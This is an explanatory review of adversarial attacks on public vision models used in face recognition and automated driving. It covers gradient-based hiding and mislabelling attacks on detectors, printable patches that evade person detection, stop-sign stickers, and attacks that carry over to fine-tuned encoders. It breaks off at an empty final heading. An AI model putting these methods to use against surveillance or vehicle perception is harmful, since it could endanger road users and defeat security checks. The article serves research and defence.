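# Adversarial robustness of public vision models in deployed systems: face detection and autonomous perception

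## How public vision models become parts of products, and how inputs can fool them

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. For a vision model, the input is an image, and the alteration may be a faint change to the pixels or a printed pattern held in front of the camera. This matters outside the laboratory because many products contain a public model, which is a trained model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together with the model's layout they determine what it computes from an image. The firm or public body that builds a public model into a finished system is the integrator. An attacker can download the same file as the integrator and experiment on it for as long as they like.

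A classifier takes a whole image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and names their classes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes one-stage detectors, which produce boxes and labels in a single pass and tend to be fast, from two-stage detectors, which first propose regions and then classify them, usually more accurately. Many detectors of both kinds produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects. Software then discards low-scoring boxes and, where several boxes overlap on one object, keeps the highest-scoring one (non-maximum suppression). An encoder, or backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, rather than a label. Similar images should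 have embeddings that are close together. The integrator builds a smaller task-specific part on top of the encoder.

### From the library to the product

Ultralytics, the company behind a popular package of detectors, describes in its documentation the usual way to build a public model into a product. The programmer loads a model that the company has already trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs, and fine-tunes it for a particular task by training it further on their own pictures. They then check it on held-out pictures and export it to a format that suits the product's chip. A building firm that wants its site cameras to detect missing helmets, a use that Ultralytics advertises, can fine-tune a general detector instead of training one from scratch. Exported models can run on very small hardware. The company's customer page describes Ultralytics software running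 on Sony's IMX500, an image sensor with a built-in processor.

Other integrators use the model unchanged. This is appealing for face recognition, because good face encoders need very large collections of labelled portraits. In *Vulnerability of Open-source Face Recognition Systems to Blackbox Attacks*, Sadman, Hasan and colleagues examined a model already trained on more than two million images of over 50,000 people, a dataset few firms could gather themselves. The model comes from InsightFace, an open-source face library. The sample code in PyPI's *InsightFace Python Library* loads the default models and marks the faces in a picture in about ten lines.

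InsightFace covers every stage of face recognition. Its best-known component is ArcFace, a training method that widens the angle between the embeddings of different people, so that pictures of the same person are grouped together and away from pictures of anyone else. MTCNN handles only the first stage, finding faces and landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, according to PyPI's *MTCNN* page. OpenCV, an older and much broader image-processing library, also includes face detectors. In migration notes mirrored at lab.trianta.dev, its developers recommend YuNet, a small neural network, for new projects. They have moved the Haar cascades, which predate the neural methods, to an add-on module.

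For general objects the common choice is YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of fast one-stage detectors that several groups have extended over the years. CLIP and DINO are encoders. OpenAI trained CLIP, which dates from January 2021, on pairs of images and captions, so that an image and a fitting description get similar embeddings. A programmer can then type in a list of labels and sort pictures by them without any further training. Meta's DINO models learn from images alone, without captions or labels. (Confusingly, a detector of the same name turns up in robustness studies, including that of Winter and colleagues. It is a different model.)

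Baidu's Apollo and the Autoware Foundation's Autoware are open-source systems for automated vehicles, with separate modules for perception, planning and control. The company comma.ai publishes openpilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes ordinary cars while the driver supervises.

### How widely integrators use them

The available figures are mostly download counts. In October 2026, pepy.tech's *opencv-python* page, which counts downloads from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, showed 1.23 billion total downloads and 32.0 million in thirty days. That agrees with OpenCV's own figure of "more than a million installs per day". Pepy.tech's *opencv-python-headless* page showed another 40.1 million downloads in thirty days for a second edition of the library, which leaves out the code for opening windows on a screen. In late November 2026, pepy.tech's *ultralytics* page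 showed 230.4 million total downloads of the Ultralytics package and 5.1 million in thirty days.

Face libraries have smaller download counts. In April 2026, code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* page listed 252,344 monthly downloads for InsightFace, about three years after its last packaged release. Its stars (bookmarks by other programmers) on the code-sharing site GitHub have still increased, from about 17,000 when Sadman and colleagues wrote to 30,100 in November 2026, according to Star History's *deepinsight/insightface* page. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *mtcnn* page listed 171,361 monthly downloads for MTCNN and 494 code repositories that depend on it. Pepy.tech's *facenet-pytorch* page listed 137,150 downloads in thirty days for facenet-pytorch, a package that includes its own copy of MTCNN.

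These download figures don't show how many products, or even how many people, use the software. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate". Repeat installations from a local cache are not counted, mirrors can raise or lower the figure, and scripts inflate it. A firm whose servers reinstall everything each time they test new code may account for thousands of downloads without selling anything. Download counts on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have a similar problem. According to the site's *Models Download Stats*, every request for certain small files counts as a download, and its *Publisher Analytics* adds that repeat requests by one user are counted too.

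Download counts can fall sharply within months. One widely used version of CLIP had 28.8 million monthly downloads on a Hugging Face list in April 2026 and 6.4 million in August. DeepFace, another face library, had 502,201 downloads in thirty days on its pepy.tech page in August, and 77,536 on a copy of that page from some time after 9 October. These drops seem more likely to come from a few automated systems downloading less often than from products disappearing that quickly.

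Download counts can also be far too low, because an integrator may download a model once and copy it into every camera it makes. Ultralytics, whose package sends anonymised statistics back to the company, claimed in September 2025 that its models "run an astonishing 2 billion usages every single day", but it did not define a usage. If each video frame counted as one, a single camera running round the clock at 30 frames a second would produce about 2.6 million a day, and fewer than 800 such cameras would account for the two billion. If a usage means one start of the program, the number of devices could be much larger.

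Download counts also don't show what people use a model for. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP puts "any deployed use case" out of scope and rules out face recognition and surveillance however well the model performs, but the monthly total doesn't show how many downloaders follow these limits. Sadman and colleagues write that commercial applications use open-source face models, though they don't name any.

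The download counts show only that developers fetch these components constantly, favor a few of them, and keep downloading old releases. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads, though this includes models of every kind, not just vision models. Version 8.3.62 of the Ultralytics package, from an earlier series, still made up 2.8% of the package's downloads in the last quarter, or about 381,000. An attacker who studies a few popular files, including old ones, is therefore studying what many developers start from.

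### Two pipelines

Inside a product the model is one step of several. The two sequences that matter most here are these:

Faces: camera image → detect → align → embed → compare

Vehicles: camera image → detect → track → plan → control

In a face recognition system, the detector finds a face and its landmarks. Alignment then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the eyes are always in the same place, which makes encoding easier. The encoder turns the aligned crop into an embedding. The software then computes the embedding's similarity to one or more stored embeddings and reports a match if a score exceeds a threshold.

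The integrator can change that threshold. The InsightFace demonstration that Sadman and colleagues tried gives scores from 0 to 1, with a default threshold of 0.2. They took pictures of well-known people, swapped in or blended faces, and compared the results with the originals. In three trials the swapped faces scored about 0.31 to 0.33, and the program accepted all of them. A threshold of 0.4 would have rejected them, but it would still have accepted the blended faces, which scored between 0.45 and 0.65. A stricter threshold also rejects more genuine users. Three pairs of pictures are too few to give an error rate, but they show that the product's answer depends on a number outside the model. It also depends on whether the product has liveness detection, a check that a living person and not a photograph is in front of the camera. InsightFace does not claim to defend against such tricks,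 so an integrator who wants the check has to add it.

In a vehicle, the detector processes a stream of camera frames, often alongside data from radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The tracker links boxes from one frame to the next and estimates how each object moves, so the vehicle can keep tracking a pedestrian whom the detector misses in a single frame. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and the controller turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some systems combine several of these stages. In openpilot, a single neural network handles much of the processing between camera images and a proposed path.

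In both sequences, an attack can succeed at two levels. It succeeds at the component level if the model's output is wrong, such as when the detector misses a stop sign. It succeeds at the system level if the whole product does the wrong thing, such as when the car drives through the junction. System-level success requires the error to persist through every step between the model's output and the product's action.

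### Why a small change can have a large effect

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The usual mathematical form, which Winter and colleagues also adopt, starts from the loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from the right answer. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. For a model with weights θ, an image x and its correct label y, the attacker looks for the change d that achieves

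max L(x + d, θ, y), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i.

The cap e keeps the altered image looking like the original. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, so they also favor changes that bring the output closer to that answer. An attacker has more possible targets in a detector than in a classifier, because a detector's loss typically has three parts: whether a box contains an object, the object's class, and where the edges of the box lie.

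The standard explanation for why a change too faint to notice can matter, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues put forward in the 2010s, is that an image has very many inputs and their small effects add up. A model much simpler than any real one could multiply each input by a weight and sum the results into a score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. In this example, every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. The attacker may change each input by 4/255, about 0.0157, which is four of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

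The attacker adds 4/255 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. Each input now pushes the score up by 0.001 × 4/255, or about 0.0000157. That is nothing much, but there are 150,528 such pushes in the same direction:

150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36

Now let a coin toss choose each sign. Most of the pushes cancel, and the typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

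√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006

Suppose a score above zero means "face" and an image without a face scores −2. The chosen change raises the score to 0.36, so the model detects a face. Random noise of the same strength typically moves the score by only about 0.006. To have the same typical effect, the noise would have to be about 388 times stronger, or about six times the whole range from black to white. A model that works well on grainy pictures may therefore still fail against a deliberate change, and an integrator learns rather little about that risk from tests with random noise.

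For small enough changes to its input, a real network behaves approximately like a weighted sum, and anyone who has the weights can calculate how strongly each pixel value affects the loss at the current input. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss, recalculates, and repeats.

### Kinds of attack

That calculation requires access to the model. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the target's weights and black-box otherwise. A black-box attacker can send images to the product and observe its outputs, or can develop the attack on a surrogate, a substitute model that the attacker holds, and hope that it also works on the target. The second approach is called a transfer attack. Some attackers optimise against several surrogates at once, on the theory that a change that fools all of them is more likely to fool the target. Winter and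 colleagues also recognise a grey-box setting, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the target. A fine-tuned public model fits that description well, since the attacker has the original weights but not the fine-tuned ones.

A limit on how much each pixel can change suits an attacker who can edit the image file. An attacker in front of a camera usually cannot do that and has to change the scene instead, commonly with an adversarial patch. This is a visible, printable pattern that covers one area and is optimised to fool a model. Its colours can be as strong as the printer allows, but it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change.

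The two outcomes of most concern in attacks on detectors are hiding and appearing. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected. It has to push every candidate box on that object below the score threshold, because one surviving box is enough for a detection. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. Some appearing attacks exploit non-maximum suppression. Winter and colleagues describe one that shrinks the candidate boxes until they no longer overlap, so the software treats them as separate objects and keeps them all.

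In all of these cases, the model is the file its makers meant to publish, and the attacker controls only its input. An attacker can also tamper with the model or the software around it. Tampering with the model can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the image contains a chosen trigger. *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (Schneier, 2024) describes an attack on the surrounding software, the December 2024 compromise of the Ultralytics package. Making a model robust to adversarial examples does not protect against a malicious installer.

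Researchers and practitioners disagree about how much danger the public availability of these models adds. Some think published weights expose every product built on them, because an attacker can privately refine an attack on the model the product runs, or on a closely related one. Others think the danger is overstated, because an attack that works in the laboratory still has to work despite the camera, the integrator's changes and the rest of the pipeline before it makes a product do anything wrong. A third group considers tampered models and software the greater danger, because an attacker who controls what the integrator downloads does not need to fool the model.

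## The view that published weights expose every product built on them

The simplest case for this view is a product that contains a public model exactly as published. Anyone who downloads the same file has the product's weights, so the attack is white-box even if nobody outside the firm has seen the product's code. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, assume that attackers "can directly download publicly available pre-trained encoders from open platforms". The view also requires that attacks developed on the downloaded file work as printed objects in front of a camera, and that they work against the altered versions of the model that many integrators ship.

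### The detector's three losses

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, describe their attack on detectors as "reversing the training process". They keep the weights fixed and change the picture, one small step at a time:

x ← x − α · sign(∂L/∂x)

∂L/∂x is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction, and α is the size of the step. After each step, the program trims any pixel change that exceeds the cap. A minus sign in front of α lowers the loss, and a plus sign raises it. The result depends on which loss the attacker picks and what the attacker enters as the correct answer.

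Chow and colleagues explain the method using YOLOv3, which gives each candidate box an objectness score C between 0 and 1, four numbers for position and size, and a probability for each class. C estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. The objectness loss is −log C for a box that should contain an object and −log(1 − C) for a box that should not.

To hide objects, the attacker enters an empty scene as the correct answer and lowers the loss. An empty scene has nothing to locate or name, so the position and class terms drop out, and minimising the rest of the loss pushes every C towards zero. For example, a pedestrian's box with C = 0.9 and a probability of 0.95 for "person" has a loss of −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.30 under the false answer and a final score of 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. If the attacker gets C down to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.11 and the score to about 0.10, and the software discards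 the box even though the probability for "person" is still 0.95.

Raising the same loss instead increases every C, so the detector reports many objects on an empty road. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets up its appearing attack this way.

An attacker can use the class loss to change a label without moving the box. The attacker sets the true boxes with a false class name as the target, then changes the image to lower the loss. The objectness and position terms keep each box in place while the class term changes the label. In one example, every stop sign is labeled an umbrella, and the detector still finds the person and the car in the same pictures.

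The remaining component, the position loss, adds up the squared errors in a box's centre and size. Raising it shifts or stretches the box off the object. This seems less useful to attackers by itself, since a misplaced box still indicates that something is there. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection (2024)* lists several methods that target box shape, among them R-AP and DPatch, and these also target a second component. R-AP attacks two-stage detectors by lowering the objectness of the proposed regions and shifting their boxes off target, so an object that is still detected despite the lower objectness gets an inaccurate box.

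*TOG* reports that, without an attack, YOLOv3 had a mean average precision (mAP, the standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0 to 100) of 54.89 on 5,000 COCO test pictures. The hiding attack cut it to 0.51 and the appearing attack to 5.89. Mislabelling cut it to 0.90 or 7.02, depending on how the attackers chose the wrong label. The attacks changed no pixel value by more than about 3% of the brightness range. For one of the detectors, hiding the objects in a picture took 0.37 seconds on a gaming graphics card.

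Chow and colleagues also computed a single fixed pattern that hides objects in any picture. Computing it took eight hours for one detector, but adding it to a new picture took about a thousandth of a second. The pattern did less damage than attacks tailored to each picture. YOLOv3 still had an mAP of 12.73 on COCO, and the mAP of another detector, SSD512, fell from 79.83 to 46.17 on a different set of pictures.

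These detectors are old, and newer ones differ in some details. For example, Ultralytics' models from YOLOv8 onwards have no separate objectness score, so a hiding attack on them has to lower the class scores instead. But the method needs only a loss and a gradient, and anyone who downloads a current model can compute both. A more serious limit is that the attacker in these experiments edits the image file, which is realistic for a website that accepts uploads but much less so for a car.

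### Printing the attack

A pattern computed for one exact grid of pixel values tends to stop working once somebody prints it and photographs it from a slightly different angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, met this difficulty by moving the camera into the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformations, looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

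E [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T.

T is the range of changes that can affect how the model sees the object, such as the camera moving closer or turning, the light dimming, or the sensor adding noise. Each t is one random draw from that range. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer y under those conditions, d measures how different the altered object x′ looks from the original x, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives that difference. E is the average over all the draws. The program can't try every possible view, so at each step it draws a new batch, computes how the pattern should change for each view, and applies the average change.

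An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose one pattern produces the wrong answer with probability 0.99 head-on but only 0.05 from each of three other views, while a second pattern produces it with probability 0.7 from all four. An attacker who optimised only for the head-on view would choose the first pattern. The method chooses the second because its average log P is about −0.36, compared with about −2.25 for the first. Any view in which a pattern almost never works lowers its average sharply, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number.

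To make an adversarial patch, the attacker replaces log P with a detector's loss and often drops the term d, because a patch doesn't have to look like anything in particular.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a public classifier, InceptionV3, using randomly chosen wrong labels as targets. In simulation, they made 200 textured 3D objects and viewed each in 100 random poses. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of the poses. They also 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly in 2, and the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. A change that works across a wider range of conditions generally has to be more visible.

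Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to road signs. They thought simulated distortions might miss some physical effects, so they added photographs of real signs at different distances, angles and light levels. They also confined the change to the surface of the sign, penalised colours that printers reproduce badly, and shaped the change to look like graffiti, which most passers-by ignore.

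In their best-known result, a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused a classifier of American road signs to label it "Speed Limit 45". The classifier made this error at all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tried, between 5 and 40 feet. The margin was sometimes narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the false label scored 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. Stickers that imitated graffiti lettering worked in only two thirds of the positions. The researchers then drove towards the sign from about 250 feet, at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone. The abstract stickers produced the chosen wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames, and a full poster of an altered stop sign did so in all of them.

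The stop-sign experiment tested two classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, using signs they had cropped out of each frame by hand, although it is often cited as though it had fooled a car. When they used rougher, partly random crops, the rate at which the American classifier gave the intended wrong label in stationary tests fell to about 70%, though it still gave some wrong label about 90% of the time. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-cropping with software that finds round signs, and reported success rates above 90% in drive-by tests. It also altered company logos so that its system read them as traffic signs. A classifier trained only on traffic signs labels any picture as a traffic sign, and only a confidence threshold stops that label from being passed on.

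A person is a harder target than a stop sign, since people differ in clothes, build and pose. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch about 40 centimetres square that a person can hold in front of the body to avoid detection by YOLOv2. They optimised it over many photographs of different people, with random changes of rotation, size, noise and brightness, and they compared several losses. All the figures below are for patches that they pasted digitally into test pictures:

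| What the patch lowers | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no patch) | 100% |
| Nothing (random noise) | 87.14% |
| Class score only | 77.58% |
| Objectness × class score | 39.31% |
| Objectness only | 26.46% |

The 100% figure is true by construction, because the researchers used the detector's own output as the list of people to find. Lowering the class score alone did little better than random noise. It tends to move the label from "person" to another class, and one patch that lowered both the class score and objectness came to look like a teddy bear to people and to the detector. Lowering objectness alone does not shift the label this way. A printed patch also worked in front of a real camera, but the evidence is video footage without a success rate, and Thys and colleagues found that the holder had to keep the patch in the right place on the body.

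Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, went further with public versions of YOLOv3 and another detector, Faster R-CNN. They noticed that detectors rely on context and detect a stop sign on a roadside pole more easily than the same sign elsewhere. They therefore optimised their patterns against realistic backgrounds, and disturbed the features inside the network as well as its final scores. Outdoors, their hiding attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, averaged over four viewing angles, and in 70% at 10 to 15 metres. Posters that made a false stop sign appear worked better at close range. Their success rate was over 98% at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day, but fell steeply beyond 15 metres in sunshine because of reflections.

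That distance pattern suits someone who wants to hide a sign. Zhao and colleagues cite a government table according to which a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road, so a detector that first finds the sign at 10 metres may find it too late. They also point out that Apollo's traffic-light module uses YOLO, which makes the argument more relevant to actual driving software, although they attacked standalone detectors and not Apollo itself.

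Eykholt and colleagues concluded that "future defenses should not rely on physical sources of noise", and these experiments seem to support that. Distance, angle and light weaken an attack, but an attacker who knows roughly what conditions to expect can plan for them.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

An integrator who fine-tunes a public model, or builds a new part on top of a public encoder, ships weights that nobody else has. People who hold this view think having unique weights protects the product from attack much less than it appears to.

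Write the product as F(E(x)), where E is the public encoder and F is whatever the integrator has added. The attacker has E but has never seen F. They choose a target picture x*, perhaps of a dog, and look for a small change d to their own picture x such that

E(x + d) ≈ E(x*).

F receives only the embedding. If the two embeddings are nearly the same, F will usually give the same answer for both, whether it is used to sort animals, search a photo archive or control entry to a building. The attacker doesn't need the integrator's data or even the list of possible answers. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can push E(x + d) far from E(x), so that F receives an embedding that no longer describes the picture.

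Bolun Wang and colleagues made this argument in 2018, in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. They call the public model the teacher and the product's model the student. Developers with little data often keep the teacher's early layers unchanged and retrain only the later ones. The attack alters a picture until its features at the last unchanged layer closely match those of a target picture, so the retrained layers receive almost the same input for both. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on students that recognised faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers. It worked best on students that had kept nearly all of the teacher's layers unchanged, and less well on those that had retrained more.

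The same logic applies to detectors, which usually contain a backbone that somebody else trained. Chow and colleagues describe UEA, an attack that corrupts the backbone's output features, and they expect its adversarial examples to work on other detectors with the same backbone.

AdvEncoder, which Zhou and colleagues presented in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), further reduced what an attacker needs to know. It uses the encoder, but neither the encoder's training data nor the data for the later task, to compute one fixed change or patch that an attacker can add to any picture. The attack aims to make the product give a wrong answer, but not a particular one.

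Lei and colleagues also wanted to choose which class the classifier would assign. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce a faint change tailored to each picture. Its loss penalizes both the distance between the altered picture's embedding and that of a target picture, and the visible difference between the altered picture and the original. They tested it against ten encoders trained by different methods, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier built on the encoder put the altered picture in the same class as the target picture.

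In the main experiments, the average success rate ranged from about 61% to 100%, depending on the pictures. The lowest average came from using a generator trained on CIFAR10, a general image collection, against an animal classifier. Results for individual encoders in that test ranged from 21% to 98%. When the generator was also trained on animal pictures, the average rose to 97.7%. An attacker who knows roughly what sort of pictures the product handles can therefore do much better, even if they know nothing else about the task.

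Lei and colleagues then let the integrator fine-tune the encoder itself, and the attack still succeeded on average in 84% to 100% of cases across six encoders. In their explanation, a well-trained encoder changes little during fine-tuning because most of the learning takes place in the newly added part. This is the most direct evidence for inheritance, but the test was undemanding. The encoders were small networks trained on CIFAR10, and the new task was STL10, a dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR10. An integrator who fine-tunes on X-rays or thermal images would presumably change the encoder more, and these results don't show how much of the attack would survive.

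Lei and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that integrators download in large numbers, and reached average success rates between 89% and nearly 100%. When they replaced the changes tailored to each picture with one fixed change for all pictures, average success fell to between 9% and 76%. Choosing the product's answer this way seems to require a new calculation for each picture, which makes the method more practical for uploaded images than for printed posters.

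*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes an attack on the encoders' attention. DINOv2 and the versions of CLIP attacked in the paper are vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and compute how much weight each square should give every other square. These weights are the model's attention. The attack changes the picture so that the new attention overlaps as little as possible with the original, which moves weight from the squares that mattered to squares that didn't. It also pushes the embedding away from its original position. The attack needs no labels, captions or knowledge of the downstream task.

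With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, the attack had these effects on products of quite different kinds:

- CLIP's accuracy at sorting 1,000 ImageNet pictures without task-specific training fell to 0%.
- BLIP-2, a captioning system, wrote captions for COCO pictures whose score for similarity to human captions fell from 1.29 to 0.07, although the researchers had computed the changes on CLIP alone.
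- Depth estimates from a part added to DINOv2 had roughly three times their normal error.
- In outlining objects, the overlap between DINOv2-based predictions and the true regions fell from 0.42 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The part of the attack that shifts the embedding did more harm to classification and image search, which depend on a summary of the whole picture, while the part that disturbs attention did more harm to captioning, depth estimation and outlining, which depend on where things are. "A single attack could affect multiple applications," Silva and colleagues write, and they have good evidence of this for these encoders. The depth and outlining tests used components added to DINOv2 encoders, so the experiments show what happens when integrators build on a shared encoder, but not what happens after they retrain it heavily.

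### From the laboratory to apps

In *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), Yujin Huang and colleagues looked for the same weakness in finished software. An Android app that runs its model on the phone has to include the model file in its install package. The researchers extracted these files from hundreds of Google Play apps and compared the models with one another and with pretrained models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public model library. Many of the apps' models closely resembled each other, and fine-tuned versions of public models were common.

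They then chose ten real apps, found the public model most similar to each app's own, and used it to attack the app's model. All ten attacks succeeded. Ten apps are too few to estimate how many of the others would fail, and models are easier to get from phone apps because the user already has the file. But the study does show the steps of the argument together in apps that people had installed: the developers had started from a public model, outsiders could identify it, and knowing it helped them fool the fine-tuned version.

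### What the view takes for granted

All of this assumes that the attacker can tell which model the product uses. If the product is a phone app, they can open the package and look. For products that only return answers, Wang and colleagues make one picture per candidate teacher, designed to drive that teacher's final features close to zero. A student built on that teacher then receives almost no signal from those features, so it spreads its confidence unusually evenly across the classes. An attacker can submit one such picture for each well-known model and see which one produces this even spread.

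The model in a car is harder for an attacker to obtain. Sitawarin and colleagues consider it conceivable that an attacker could "purchase or rent a vehicle of the kind that is to be attacked", query its classifier and train a close copy, but they attacked a recognition system of their own, not one extracted from a car. Without the car's model or a close copy, an attacker has to rely on attacks transferring between unrelated models. Transfer was weak for both Thys and colleagues' patch and Silva and colleagues' attack on attention.

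The view also assumes that a wrong output matters. Thys and colleagues treat every missed detection as an alarm that fails to sound, which makes sense if the alarm depends on a single picture, but a surveillance camera takes many. If a patch leaves a 26% chance of detection in each frame and the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden through ten frames would be 0.735¹⁰, or less than 5%. But neighbouring frames are very similar, so a patch that works in one will often work in the next. The true chance is therefore probably higher, though the success rate for single pictures isn't enough to calculate it.

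Combining frames can also favour the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues expect a vehicle to take a majority vote over several frames before it acts. If a sticker produces the same wrong label in 84.8% of frames, that label would normally win the vote. Their experiment measured only the label, so it could not show whether the car would then drive through the junction.

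## The view that the danger is overstated

Researchers who think the danger is overstated mostly accept that public models are easy to fool in a laboratory, but they doubt that real attackers will bother. Published weights mainly help someone optimise a pattern to fool the model. If attackers can get what they want with a bag, a mask or a traffic cone, publishing the weights adds little to the danger. An older argument was that these patterns stop working once the camera moves.

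### Distance and angle

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a car photographs a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches. They expected an altered sign to fool the detector from only a few of those positions.

They photographed stop signs from a car and used a public YOLO model to compute three altered versions of each of 100 signs, each by a different method. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For so small a sheet, that is like viewing a real sign from a few metres away. YOLO detected these shares of the signs:

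| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a search for the smallest change | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres the many-step attack more than halved the detection rate, and at 1.5 metres it made almost no difference. But the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack had few left to hide. A second measure counts only signs that the detector found without an attack. By that measure, 32% of the many-step patterns stopped working at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres.

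Lu and colleagues' explanation is that a camera loses the pattern's fine detail at a distance. But distance doesn't weaken every pattern. Their attacks on a traffic-sign classifier produced coarser patterns, and one of these attacks worked better from further away. The recognition rate for the altered signs was 47% at 0.5 metres and only 7% at 1.5 metres.

The researchers then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to its ordinary errors. Otherwise the altered and unaltered prints gave similar results. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames. If attacks are weaker at a distance, the car will already have many correct frames when it gets close to the sign, and a few wrong ones won't change the result.

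The test's weak point is that the researchers optimised each pattern for a single view. They recognised this, and ended by asking whether anyone could make examples that work under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

Within months, Athalye and colleagues answered with a method designed for this problem, averaging over many views. Three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, soon changed their position. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they made physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although this required large changes. Zhao and colleagues' later hiding attack on YOLOv3 worked better from further away, so an approaching car that took a majority vote over frames would have started with wrong ones.

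Tracking objects across frames "raise[s] the bar for attack", according to *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), but carefully made examples can get past it. Part of the 2017 argument still holds for the complete vehicle, the subject of *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), because a sign attack that fools a detector can still fail in a whole driving system.

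### Which attackers need small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, were less interested in whether the attacks work than in who would want to use them. They reviewed well over fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives an ordinary picture at random, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues wanted to know which real attackers have to obey such rules, so they listed five levels of freedom and looked for a real system to match each:

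- **The content must survive.** Somebody who illegally streams a boxing match has to evade a copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate strange cropping or a thick border.
- **The input must not look suspicious.** A banned person who has to pass a face recognition camera and a guard can use any disguise that looks like a real face.
- **The input must carry a message.** A spammer can design an advertising image from scratch to evade the filter.
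- **Anything goes.** A thief with a stolen phone can hold whatever they like in front of its camera.
- **Nobody must be able to tell the input from the original.** They found no convincing example.

Papers on small adversarial changes usually use the stop sign as their example, but Gilmer and colleagues think it is a poor one. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. A detector will miss a knocked-over sign at any distance and in any light, and the attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so a car's designers have to plan for missing signs even if no one attacks them.

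Human review also affects which attack an attacker chooses. A driver who wants to avoid camera fines gains little from a number plate that only software misreads, because the error sends the photograph to a human reviewer. Fake mud or a spray that overexposes the photograph prevents the reviewer from reading the plate as well.

The simplest attacker Gilmer and colleagues describe submits unaltered pictures until the model makes a mistake. If a detector misses 5% of pictures and its errors are independent, an attacker who submits 20 pictures has a 64% chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.95²⁰). Gilmer and colleagues therefore object to defences that resist small changes but increase the rate of ordinary errors. They also attacked a leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits by drawing random lines across the digits. Without using the classifier's weights, they needed a median of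 six tries to cause an error.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued in a separate passage that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. That seems right for products built on public models, because an optimised pattern may work on demand against every product that contains the same model file, whereas a chance mistake gives the attacker only one picture that the model gets wrong.

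### What security teams see

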